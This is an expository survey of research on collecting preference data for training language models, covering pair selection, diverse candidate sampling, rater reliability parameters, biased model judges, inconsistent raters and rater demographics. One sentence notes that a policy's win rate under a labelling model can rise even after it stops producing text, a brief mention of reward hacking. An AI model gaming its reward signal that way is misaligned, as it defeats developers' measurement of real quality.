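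Raters usually see at most about four responses at once, so the results for sets of four matter more for preference data. When a model wrote the four responses independently, on average only 15% of sets included a response that reflected traditional values, and 30% included one that reflected survival values. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably raise these percentages.

A larger pool would help somewhat. Sixteen independent responses, as in the DeepMind experiment, are equivalent to four sets of four, so at most 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%, of such pools would include a traditional response. The share is lower if some prompts almost never produce one. A selection rule could favour pools that include one if its features distinguish traditional responses from others. The trace criterion would do little to favour these pools, because it puts almost no weight on qualities that hardly vary among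 the policy's own responses.

Zhang and colleagues instead changed how the model writes the candidates. In what they call negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely in the same set. To do this, they told one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". They named none of the study's values in the instruction, yet the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%.

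They then tested whether models could learn from such candidates, using prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset with raters from many countries. They obtained candidates for each prompt in three ways: independently from Llama-3.3-70B, independently from 21 models, and by negatively correlated sampling from Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o simulated a rater who always prefers one of the four values. The table gives the results for DPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Each result is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged that the trained model expressed the value more than the original did, so 50% means that the model learned nothing.

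| Preferred value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Negatively correlated candidates gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases across four training methods and two model sizes. They helped even with the values that models already express by default, because a rater who prefers secular responses can't show that preference when all four responses are secular. Using 21 models instead of one helped far less than asking one model for variety.

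This experiment shows that how the candidate responses are written can determine whether a preference is learnable at all. It cannot show how well a model would learn the mixed preferences of real people, because each simulated rater cares about a single value and the same GPT-4o judge grades the outcome. Zhang and colleagues later used the method for Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons with labels from 3,603 people in the same five countries.

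*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) also changes how the responses are generated. For some comparisons, it draws one response from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference policy and the other from a version pulled back toward it. The two responses then tend to differ in whatever training is currently changing. This should sharpen a contrast the policy is already learning, but it won't produce one that never appears in the policy's responses.

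### Why the studies disagree

| Study | How it chooses pairs | Candidates per prompt | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Most varied predictions | 16, from the current policy | Win rate | Selection ahead |
| Shen and colleagues | D-optimality | 10, written in advance | Ranking and best of 500 | Selection ahead |
| Lin et al. | Least explored gradients | 3, from the current policy | Average reward | Selection mostly ahead |
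| Singhal and colleagues | Disagreement between reward models | 20, from the current policy | Win rate | Selection ahead, with free extra labels |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Largest predicted score difference | Several, from the current policy | Win rate and standard tests | No consistent gain |

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the different baselines. DeepMind's tenfold gain is over offline training, whereas *Random Is Hard to Beat* used online training with random sampling too. The training method may also matter. Asghari and colleagues tried online training without a separate reward model, as in DPO, and could not make it competitive.

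The selection rule probably explains most of the rest. The four rules that performed well select pairs that target gaps in the model's knowledge, while the one that failed selects pairs with large score differences. A similar rule also failed in one of Lin et al.'s tests. The favourable results call for caution because, in all four studies, the researchers tested their own method and had more reason to tune it than the alternatives.

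The candidate pool limits what any selection rule can achieve. DeepMind's algorithm picks one pair out of 120 for each prompt, and ActiveDPO picks one pair in 60 across many prompts. If all the responses to a prompt are similar, even 120 pairs offer little choice. None of the five studies varied how the candidates were written, so a weak result could come from a poor rule or from a pool of similar responses.

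The comparison also depends on how success is measured. A better ranking of 500 responses doesn't guarantee a better policy, and a policy's win rate under the labelling model can rise even when it has stopped producing any text.

Models supplied the labels in all five studies, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Selection could be less useful with human labels, because reward models may disagree most about responses that are long, technical or subtly wrong, and people may miss the difference that matters in those responses. A selection rule that favors disagreement would then choose the pairs that people label least reliably. Experiments cannot detect this problem if they use a simulated rater whose errors depend only on the score difference.

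One experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would start every run from the same model, use the same number of labels and train online, with three choices that vary independently:

- random pairs or the pairs with the most uncertain predictions
- independent or negatively correlated candidates
- labels from people or from a reward model trained on those people's earlier labels

This gives eight combinations. A ninth policy, trained offline on random pairs, would show how much online training contributes. New raters would compare each trained policy's responses with the starting model's, without knowing which model wrote which, and standard tests would check for collapse.

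The label source would explain the disagreement if selection helped with simulated labels but not with human ones, and the candidate pool would explain it if selection helped only with negatively correlated candidates.

Measuring the results would be fairly cheap. About 3,100 comparisons across the eight main combinations would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point average effect of selection on the win rate, ignoring variation between runs, because every comparison helps to estimate the effect of all three choices. Detecting a five-point difference between the effect of selection with human labels and its effect with simulated ones would take four times as many. The training labels would cost much more. With 10,000 labels per run and three runs for each of the four combinations that use human labels, the developer would need 120,000 human labels, about half as many as Community Alignment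 contains.

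## Raters as measuring instruments

Most of the selection rules so far treat every label as if the same person had given it, but raters often disagree. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) reports that raters and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three early projects, including InstructGPT.

One way to handle disagreement among raters is to treat them like thermometers that all measure the same temperature, some with more noise than others. A developer who knows how noisy each thermometer is can weight its readings accordingly and decide which measurements to use it for. For preference data, this means assuming that all raters share one reward and differ only in how closely their labels follow it.

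### Three models of reliability

In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun describe three models, each more general than the last. All three use the same weights θ for everyone.

- All raters are equally reliable, and each prefers A with probability σ(zᵀθ).
- Each rater j has a rationality parameter β_j, and the probability is σ(β_j zᵀθ).
- Each rater has a separate β for every topic k, and the probability is σ(β_j^(k) zᵀθ).

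As before, β = 0 means choosing at random. The last model allows a lawyer to be reliable on contracts and careless about poetry.

Like the attention factor in Xing's model, β enters the information in one label squared:

$$\beta^2\, p(1-p)\, z z^{\top}, \qquad p = \sigma(\beta z^{\top}\theta).$$

On a near-tie, a rater with β = 2 therefore gives as much information as four raters with β = 1. As a rough test, at the advertised rates of $300 and $24 an hour and at equal speed, an expert is worth the money only if their β is at least 3.5 times the generalist's.

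### When a less reliable rater reveals more

A high β can make a label less informative when one response scores much higher than the other. The table gives the information in one label about the score difference, β²p(1−p).

| Score difference | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.235 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.137 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.089 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

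At a score difference of 3, the rater with β = 2 picks the worse response about once in 400 labels, so nearly every label is the one the developer expected. The rater with β = 0.8 picks it about once in 12. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) points out that such mistakes show how large the difference is, because people rarely confuse responses that are far apart. For a given score difference, the most informative rater is the one for whom β times that difference is about 2.4, which again means 92% agreement. A rater with β = 2 is more informative than one with β = 1 when the score difference is below about 1.66.

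Less reliable raters have this advantage only when the developer wants to measure the size of the difference between two responses. To learn which response is better, the developer should ask the most reliable rater, if all raters cost the same. The size matters for training because the best policy's probabilities depend on exp(r/τ), but the developer can infer it from raters' mistakes only if β is known.

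A developer who can also choose the pair has less reason to use an unreliable rater. With a single feature, the information depends on β and z only through their product, so showing a reliable rater a closer pair works just as well. For example, a rater with β = 2 who sees a pair 1.2 apart provides exactly as much information as a rater with β = 0.8 who sees a pair 3 apart. With several features, reliable raters have a clear advantage on trade-offs, where two very different responses score about the same, so those comparisons should go to them.

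Liu, Shi and Sun prove that the most reliable rater is not necessarily the most informative, and take this as a reason to include people from other fields when judging legal answers. That conclusion goes beyond their model, in which someone without legal training differs from a lawyer only by making more mistakes. To support it, they would need a model in which people from different fields notice or value different things.

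### Earlier work on selecting raters

The simplest rule, which Freedman and colleagues attribute to a 2022 paper by Daniels-Koch and Freedman, is to ask the rater with the highest β. Barnett and colleagues instead calculate how much one more label from each available rater is expected to reduce the error in the estimated weights. They tested this on simulated restaurant recommendations, with three features and 21 raters whose β ran from 0 to 4. Across 100 labels on randomly chosen pairs, their method beat asking the most reliable rater, asking a random one and always asking one with β = 1. It chose high-β raters at the start, to learn which restaurants were better, and lower-β raters later, to estimate how much better they were.

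The simulation strongly favours less reliable raters because its score differences are very large. If two restaurants differ by three points in cleanliness, which has a weight of 5, their scores differ by 15. A rater with β = 1 would then choose the worse restaurant about three times in ten million, so only the raters with the lowest β made a useful number of mistakes. Score differences between two responses from the same language model are usually much smaller.

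Freedman and colleagues add prices for raters' labels and let the system decide at each step whether to act on its current information or pay a rater for a label. Their algorithm plans several steps ahead, whereas Barnett and colleagues consider only the next label. In one application, a simulated vaccine trial, the "raters" are COVID-19 tests that differ in accuracy and cost. A strategy that never tested anyone earned slightly more on average because it saved the cost of testing, but it never identified which vaccine worked best.

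The main experiment by Freedman and colleagues simulates a system that recommends research papers to a student and can ask three professors for advice. The system did much better when it chose the professor than when it was assigned one at random. Random assignment was easy to beat, because the professors' β values were 0, 0.01 and 50, so two of the three answered almost at random. Freedman and colleagues note that the professor with β = 0.01 can sometimes be more informative than the one with β = 50, who never errs and whose answers therefore don't show how large a difference is. This is true for a single label, but estimating one score difference with a standard error of 1 would take 40,000 labels from the professor with β = 0.01, and each simulated task lasted only 1,000 steps.

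### Choosing the pair and the rater together

Both of these methods take the pairs as given. Liu, Shi and Sun choose the pair and the rater together, by greedy D-optimal selection. After a first batch of labels, their algorithm computes β²p(1−p)zᵀΣz for every combination of comparison and rater. This is the usual greedy criterion with the rater's β for that topic included. The algorithm then collects a label for the combination with the largest value, refits θ and repeats.

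As the number of labels grows, the result approaches the D-optimal design over all combinations of comparison and rater. That design is at least as good as one that selects only comparisons or only raters, because the optimization also covers those designs.

In a simulation, most of the gain from selecting raters and pairs jointly came from the pairs. The simulation had 10,000 comparisons with five features, and 20 raters whose β varied between 0 and 2 by topic, and each method collected 1,000 labels. The reported determinants, converted into label counts, imply that matching the precision of joint selection would take about eight times as many labels with random collection, 3.4 times as many when selecting only raters, and 1.5 times as many when selecting only pairs.

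Selecting labels one at a time took 1,001 seconds of computing, while selecting them in batches of 100 took 18 seconds. The batch version takes the 100 combinations with the highest individual values, so it can select near-duplicates, but in this simulation it needed only about 11% more labels to do equally well.

### The PRISM experiment

Liu, Shi and Sun then turned to PRISM, whose raters scored responses on a 100-point scale. They converted the scores into 42,306 comparisons, sorted the raters into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics, and estimated a β for each group on each topic. Each method could use up to 5,000 labels to fit a reward model on 3,072 features from Gemma 7B. To test each reward model, they took the response it ranked highest among the two to four responses to a prompt, and looked up the score a person had given that response.

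| What the method selects | Average score, batches of 50 | Average score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and raters | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Raters only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pairs only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random collection) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Joint selection beat random collection by between half a point and one point. Selecting pairs alone did worse than random collection, even though it had provided most of the gain in the simulation. Liu, Shi and Sun report that joint selection's lead over every other method is statistically significant. But random collection's results at the two batch sizes differ by 0.6 points, and batch size should not matter when nothing is being selected. Chance or some unreported difference between the runs can therefore shift a result by as much as the smaller of joint selection's two gains.

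The differences were larger on one public benchmark. On an easy set of comparisons from AlpacaEval, the reward model from joint selection identified the better response 90–91% of the time, compared with 79–81% for random collection. On programming tasks, it did so 56–63% of the time, compared with 53–60% for random collection.

It is unclear where the labels in the PRISM experiment came from. Each PRISM comparison has a label from the person who had that conversation. If the algorithm assigns the comparison to a different group, the dataset contains no label from that group. The paper does not explain what happened then, and says only that preferences follow the model with a β for each rater and topic. There are three possibilities:

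- The researchers simulated the missing labels from the fitted model. The experiment then shows that the algorithm works if its assumptions hold, which the simulation had already shown.
- They reused the original label and treated it as the other group's. The choice of rater then changed the β attached to a label, but not the label itself.
- They limited the choice to the group that had really judged the comparison. The labels were then genuine, but there was hardly any choice of rater.

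None of these would show what happens when a developer sends the same comparison to a lawyer instead of a student, so the experiment cannot settle whether choosing human raters by β is worthwhile.

Two more experiments, on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, avoid this problem by using three open language models as raters, since a model can label any comparison on request. Joint selection again gave the most accurate reward models. But language models may not differ from one another in the same ways people do.

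Estimating the β values also requires labels. PRISM needed 308 β values, one for each combination of group and topic, and the researchers estimated them before the selection began. A developer starting from nothing would have to pay for these labels too. The researchers also had to fix a scale, because multiplying every β by two and halving θ changes no prediction. Fixing one β would have been enough, but they set β to 1 for every group on the first topic. This assumes that all 14 groups are equally reliable on that topic, and it could distort the estimates for other topics if they are not.

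Liu, Shi and Sun tested how much errors in β matter by adding random amounts of up to 3 to values between 0 and 2. The method's performance remained stable. However, they only added upward errors, and they describe using the wrong values only for selection. A wrong β may do more harm in fitting θ, where it changes the size of the score difference inferred from the labels.

### Raters with a bias

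β can describe a rater who makes random mistakes, but not one who errs in the same direction every time. A rater who likes long responses will tend to choose the longer one even when the scores are equal. Hiring more raters with the same habit makes the estimate more precise without making it more accurate, just as averaging ten thermometers that all read two degrees too high does not give the right temperature.

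Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that if working conditions put a whole team of raters under strain, for instance through hours of reviewing disturbing material, their preferences may shift together. Averaging their labels would not remove this shift. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but has no measurements yet. Shared moods would make averages less precise even if they did not consistently favor one kind of response. If the labels on one comparison had a pairwise correlation of just 0.01, the average of 1,000 labels would be only as precise as the average of 91 independent ones.

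Bias is easier to study when the rater is a language model, because human labels then provide a standard. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du and colleagues combine a small number of human labels with many cheap labels from a model. People prefer A with probability σ(zᵀθ), while the model, called the judge, prefers A with probability

$$q = \sigma\big(z^{\top}\theta + w^{\top}a\big).$$

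Here w lists the features of the comparison that trigger the bias, such as a difference in length, and a measures how strongly the judge reacts to each. The developer has to estimate both θ and a.

Estimating a uses up some of the information about θ. If A is the information that the labels would give about θ with the bias known, D is their information about the bias, and C is the overlap between the two, then what remains is

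$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^{\top}.$$

Suppose the responses in every comparison differ by one unit in accuracy and one unit in length, and all the judge's labels are equally unpredictable. If the more accurate response is also the longer one in 90% of comparisons, the overlap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, as a share of its maximum, and 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the information about accuracy remains. All of it would remain if the more accurate response were longer half the time, and none if it were always longer, because the developer could not tell from any number of labels whether the judge likes accuracy or length. The developer should therefore look for comparisons in which the more accurate response is shorter, even if other comparisons seem just as informative.

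Du and colleagues' design does this automatically. It uses the trace criterion described earlier, which weights errors by their effect on the policy, but replaces the ordinary information matrix with I_eff.

### How selection exposes a hidden bias

A calibrated judge gives probabilities that match people's choices on average, so among all comparisons where it gives A a 70% chance, people prefer A 70% of the time. But calibration holds for a particular mix of comparisons, and selecting comparisons changes the mix, so a judge calibrated beforehand may no longer be calibrated on the selected comparisons.

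For example, suppose the judge puts the chance that people prefer the more accurate answer at 70% on every topic, but the true rate is 80% on everyday questions and 60% on legal ones. In a sample with equal numbers of both, the judge is perfectly calibrated because its two errors cancel out. Suppose a selection rule then scores legal questions as more informative, and they make up 80% of the selected set. People prefer the accurate answer 64% of the time in that set, while the judge's estimate is still 70%. A reward model fitted to the judge's labels would overrate accuracy, even though the developer had checked the judge and found nothing wrong.

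This problem affects every selection rule that uses a model's labels as if they were human.

### Results on Chatbot Arena

Du and colleagues tested the design on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with stored answers from 17 judges. They gave each method 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. They scored each method by regret, which is how much worse its policy was than one based on a reference model fitted to other human labels.

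With the bias adjustment, the criterion's average regret was 29.1% lower than without it, 18.9% lower than with D-optimal selection, and 59% lower than with random selection. Choosing the least predictable comparisons gave almost three times as much regret as choosing at random.

The adjusted design predicted 58.3% of held-out human choices correctly, barely more than the 58.2% that the unadjusted design, D-optimal selection and random selection each achieved. Regret may be a better measure of a policy's quality, but here it depends on a reference model that is also an estimate. The results show that the design brings the policy closer to that reference, but they provide little evidence about whether people would notice the difference.

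The advantage also depends on knowing how the judge is biased. In simulations where the researchers had to learn w from earlier comparisons, the adjusted design did worse than the unadjusted one when the earlier data were scarce. The two did equally well when there were about as many earlier comparisons as new judge labels, and the adjusted design did better with twice as many. The Chatbot Arena test had 8,575 earlier comparisons labelled by both people and judges, more than eight times the largest number of new judge labels, so its conditions were well within the range that favours the adjusted design. Those earlier labels did not count toward the budget. The method therefore suits a developer who already has a large archive of human labels and wants to extend it cheaply.

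### Careless, or of another opinion?

Human labels define what counts as a bias when a language model is the rater, but no such standard exists when people are the raters. This leads to the main objection to rationality parameters, which is that a person with a low β may simply have different values.

Suppose most raters care about accuracy, but one always picks the friendlier response. If the accurate response is the friendlier one in half of all comparisons, this rater agrees with the majority half the time. The fitted β is zero, as it would be for someone who tosses a coin. By the information formula, the rater's labels carry no information, so the algorithm never selects that rater again. The remaining data then come from people who agree with each other, which makes the assumption of a single shared reward look better supported than before. Freedman and colleagues state that they assume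 shared values, and they leave the question of how to combine different values to social choice theory, the study of collective decisions.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, ran into a version of this problem when they tried to filter labels from chatbot users. They show users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If a share μ of attentive people prefers the stronger model, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

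$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac12).$$

A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive, with μ = 0.6, or nearly indifferent, with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. The labels would look the same in both cases, so Cai and Li take μ as known and equal for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. This makes the experts' taste the standard for attentiveness. A user who carefully reads both responses and prefers the weaker model 70% of the time would get an estimated attentiveness near zero, and the filter would remove that user's labels.

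Some labels do not reflect any stable opinion, so the objection does not show that all disagreement reflects values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had scored nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM, the two scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, this happened in 240 of 673 cases, although some of those prompts differed in meaning. One PRISM rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

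Scores probably make comparisons look less stable than they are. A rater in a generous mood may give both responses 20 extra points without changing which one they prefer. Even so, it is hard to see what value a person could express by rating the same greeting in three such different ways.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters rated harm 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive, so their inconsistency doesn't average out.

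There are less interesting explanations for that direction. Random answers average near the middle of the scale, which is too low for very harmful prompts. A rater who gives almost everything 100 points can hardly be inconsistent, so strict raters tend to look reliable. Permissive raters may also make finer distinctions and therefore vary more. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of filter matters a great deal, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

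They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the differences in consistency, which counts against the simplest form of the objection. If the inconsistent raters were mainly a social group with its own values, those traits should have predicted who they were. But this finding concerns raters who contradict themselves, whereas a low β usually comes from contradicting other people. A developer who wants to discount careless raters needs to distinguish the two.

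Existing labels provide a first check on whether low reliability explains a group's disagreement with the common reward. Under the shared-reward model, a rater with β = 0.5 should agree with the common reward 62% of the time at a score difference of 1, and 82% of the time at a difference of 3. The rater who cares only about friendliness would agree about half the time at both differences, if friendliness is unrelated to the common score. If a group's agreement doesn't rise with the score difference, low reliability probably isn't the explanation.

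Repeated comparisons are a more direct test, because they measure noise without reference to anyone else's opinion. A rater who tosses a coin gives the same answer twice 50% of the time, while one who prefers one response 80% of the time does so 68% of the time, whatever that rater's values are. With about 45 repeated comparisons, a developer has an 80% chance of telling the two apart. That is a lot to ask of each rater but practical for a group. If a group repeats its choices reliably and still has a low β, the developer should give it its own weights θ or find out whether its members understood the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks cannot detect such misunderstandings, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every one.

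## Who labels preference data, and how much it matters

Developers have to know which groups are in the rater pool before they can give a group its own weights. Critics of preference data often argue that the raters are unrepresentative and that models therefore favour some people over others. This argument combines three claims that need separate evidence: the pool differs from the target population, groups label differently, and these differences in labels change the trained model.

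Suppose a group makes up a share s of the pool and a share t of the target population, and its members choose response A more often than everyone else does, by a gap g. The pool then overstates support for A by

$$(s-t)\,g.$$

If a group makes up 80% of the rater pool but 60% of the population, and the share of its members who prefer a given response differs from everyone else's by ten percentage points, the pool's average is off by two points. The error is zero if the groups agree or if the pool matches the population. On an evenly split comparison, a two-point error changes the fitted score difference by only about 0.08. Errors of that size matter mainly when they are all in the same direction, for example when the overrepresented group slightly prefers the more secular response in thousands of comparisons.

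### What researchers disclose about raters

Researchers usually explain how they found their raters but not who those people are. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details about raters from 1,603 papers that appeared at leading NLP venues between 2018 and 2025. The papers describe 2,667 tasks in which people judged or wrote text. They report the raters' source for about 90% of these tasks and their expertise for 87%, but language proficiency for only 24% and training for 19%. The table gives the share of tasks for which a paper reports each personal trait.

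| Trait | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The figure for education is misleading because the extraction rules counted education as reported whenever a paper described its raters as highly expert, which papers did for 37% of the later tasks. Only about 10% of tasks have any other information about education. The survey did not track race or religion. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that the field as a whole may disclose even less, because they found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation".

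The kind of person who does this work has changed too. Crowdworkers, whom researchers hire through online platforms, did 47% of the tasks in the earlier period and 25% in the later one. The share done by students, experts, hired assistants and colleagues rose from 32% to 53%. The papers' own authors did another 11% of the later tasks.

Ouyang and colleagues surveyed the roughly 40 InstructGPT raters, and 19 replied. Of those 19, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and 89% had a university degree. Anthropic surveyed the US crowdworkers behind its 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Of the 115 general raters who replied, 82% were White, compared with about 60% of US adults. In a group of 28 selected raters, 68% were White, which is within the range expected by chance for a representative group of that size.

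The two pools were skewed in very different ways, so a claim that raters are mostly Western, or mostly from poorer countries, may be true of one company but not another. Such claims are often impossible to check. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* that developers of reward models often don't document who provided the feedback. Meta's Community Alignment is one of the exceptions.

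### PRISM's raters

PRISM, the dataset that Liu, Shi and Sun used to test joint selection of pairs and raters, links every score to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through the platform Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour. Participants first described their background and what they wanted from a language model. They then held up to six conversations, mostly about their values or a controversial topic, and scored responses from 21 models.

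Kirk and colleagues matched their participants in the United Kingdom and the United States to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Each of these two samples had 300 people, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study on personalised models. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 national studies and set quotas so that each region of the world had a similar number of participants.

The result is much more varied than the early company pools, with people born in 75 countries, but still far from representative of humanity. The two census-matched samples make up 40% of the participants, while their countries have about 5% of the world's population. Recruiting similar numbers from each region also left too few people from Asia, where about 60% of humanity lives. Everyone had to be fluent in English, and 84% had already used a language model in some form, when ChatGPT was only a year old. Kirk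 and colleagues acknowledge that the participants are disproportionately White, Western and educated. Even the census-matched samples were somewhat skewed, and matching on three traits does not guarantee the right mix of religions or political views.

When raters write their own prompts, the rater pool also determines what the comparisons are about. In PRISM, older participants talked about elections and travel more than younger ones did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. Kirk and colleagues tested many such links between identity and topic, and 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Still, most topics attracted a mixture of people. For example, a cluster of nearly identical prompts about whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

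### Whether groups label differently

PRISM's opening survey suggests where to look for disagreement. Participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little variation, while reflecting a person's values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Li and colleagues compared demographic groups on these answers and found the clearest differences by religion, location and ethnicity. But the answers are a poor guide to how people label responses, because Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between them and the reasons participants later gave for choosing a response.

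Studies in which many people rate the same text provide stronger evidence, though most concern offensive language or sentiment rather than comparisons of chatbot responses. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) examines a sentiment dataset with 1,481 raters, all over 50. It measures each rater's agreement with the majority rating using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. White raters averaged 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

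The racial difference is small compared with the variation among individuals. The standard deviation within each group was about 0.26, so if one White rater and one Black rater were chosen at random, the White rater would be the one who agreed more with the majority about 55% of the time. The reported test statistic implies that race explains about 0.3% of the variation in agreement. About a third of all raters had a kappa below 0.3, so a majority vote in this dataset loses many individuals' views. Race helps very little in predicting which raters' views are lost.

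A group can still have a consistent view that differs from the majority's on a few items. A small average difference in agreement doesn't rule this out, because most items may be uncontroversial.

### One person, fifty ratings

Some reports of demographic differences come from treating ratings by the same person as independent. In the POPQUORN dataset, people rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Its creators, Pei and Jurgens (2023), found that ratings differed by gender and age. When *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed the data and allowed for some raters being stricter than others, no demographic trait had a clear effect of its own.

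The reason is that the cleaned data contain 13,036 ratings but only 262 raters, or about 50 ratings each. If a few unusually strict people happen to be women, their hundreds of strict ratings look like strong evidence about women. Suppose two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2 after allowing for differences between comments. The variance of a difference between groups is then larger by a factor of

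$$1 + (50-1)\times 0.2 = 10.8,$$

so its standard error is 3.3 times as large as an analysis of independent ratings would suggest.

The reanalysis rules out any large and uniform demographic effect on these ratings, but it does not prove that groups agree. With 262 raters divided equally between two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least a third of the standard deviation between individuals. Maurer and colleagues also tested thousands of effects at once, so they used a statistical method that pushes small and uncertain effects toward zero.

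Raters did differ on particular kinds of text. Hateful words raised older people's offensiveness ratings more than younger people's. In a second dataset, on hate speech, no trait had a clear effect alone, but the effect of age depended on politics. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, and the reverse was true of liberals. An average over all older people would hide both patterns. Maurer and colleagues also cite Homan and colleagues, who found differences between combinations of race and gender in DICES, a dataset in which many people rated the safety of the same chatbot conversations.

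To check whether such patterns are stable, Maurer and colleagues randomly split the 4,309 raters of a third, international dataset into two halves with similar demographics. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves, so demographically similar pools can lead to noticeably different conclusions.

### Attitudes and values

One moral attitude did have an effect in both halves. People who placed more importance on protecting others from harm differed from the rest in how toxic they found the comments. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier studies of hate speech. Social media habits and opinions about whether online toxicity is a problem helped a great deal in predicting ratings. Race also helped, but gender and education did not.

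In the fourth dataset that Maurer and colleagues analysed, the strongest predictors of ratings were whether a rater thought a given comment was fine to see and whether they thought it should be removed. These attitudes are of little use for recruitment, because asking about them is nearly the same as asking how toxic the comment is, and a developer can't ask before showing the rater the comment. General attitudes, such as how serious a problem the rater thinks toxicity is, avoid this difficulty.

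### A large study with steady averages

The best evidence of agreement across groups comes from Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. For each one, ten people chose the better of two actions, one showing a trait such as empathy or assertiveness and the other its opposite. The 550 raters gave about 23,000 answers.

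Men and women differed by at most two percentage points in how often they chose the action that showed the trait, on each of the four traits. Raters from England and the United States differed by at most four points. The largest difference between age groups was six points, between people aged 18 to 34, who chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, and those aged 45 to 54, who chose it 41% of the time. If everyone gave about the same number of answers, the youngest group had only about 85 people, so even that difference may be due to chance.

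These results are consistent with the weak effects of gender found elsewhere, but they don't settle the question for other traits. About 93% of the answers came from people from England or the United States, and the published breakdown doesn't cover race, religion or politics. Groups can also have the same average and still disagree about individual dilemmas. If younger people chose the empathetic action 20 percentage points more often than older people in half of the dilemmas, and 20 points less often in the other half, both groups would have the same overall rate. For preference data, the relevant question is whether groups disagree about individual comparisons in ways that depend on some feature of the responses.

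### From the pool to the model

Reward models agree with some groups more than others. Li and colleagues tested nine open reward models on PRISM. For each group of participants, they calculated how often each model preferred the same response as the participant who had scored the responses. The table shows the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

| Trait | Median gap across nine models | Range |
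|---|---|---|
| Religion | 10.1 points | 7.8–16.1 |
| English proficiency | 7.4 points | 4.2–11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 6.0 points | 3.5–8.4 |
| Location | 5.8 points | 2.7–8.1 |
| Age | 4.4 points | 1.0–5.4 |
| Education | 4.4 points | 2.5–6.0 |
| Gender | 2.3 points | 0.8–5.6 |

The order of the traits is less certain than it looks, because the gap between the best and worst group tends to grow with the number of groups. If groups of the same size do not really differ, chance alone produces a gap about two and a half times as large with eight groups as with two. Small groups, such as followers of folk religions, make the problem worse. Participants also judged responses to their own prompts, so a group may have low agreement because it asked harder questions or scored less consistently.

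Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps come from the uneven distribution of raters around the world, but they did not test this. One comparison suggests that the training data matter. Two of the reward models started from the same language model but learned from different preference data, and their gaps for religion were 14.9 and 9.9 points. However, the datasets may differ in many ways besides who labelled them, such as the topics and the models that wrote the responses.

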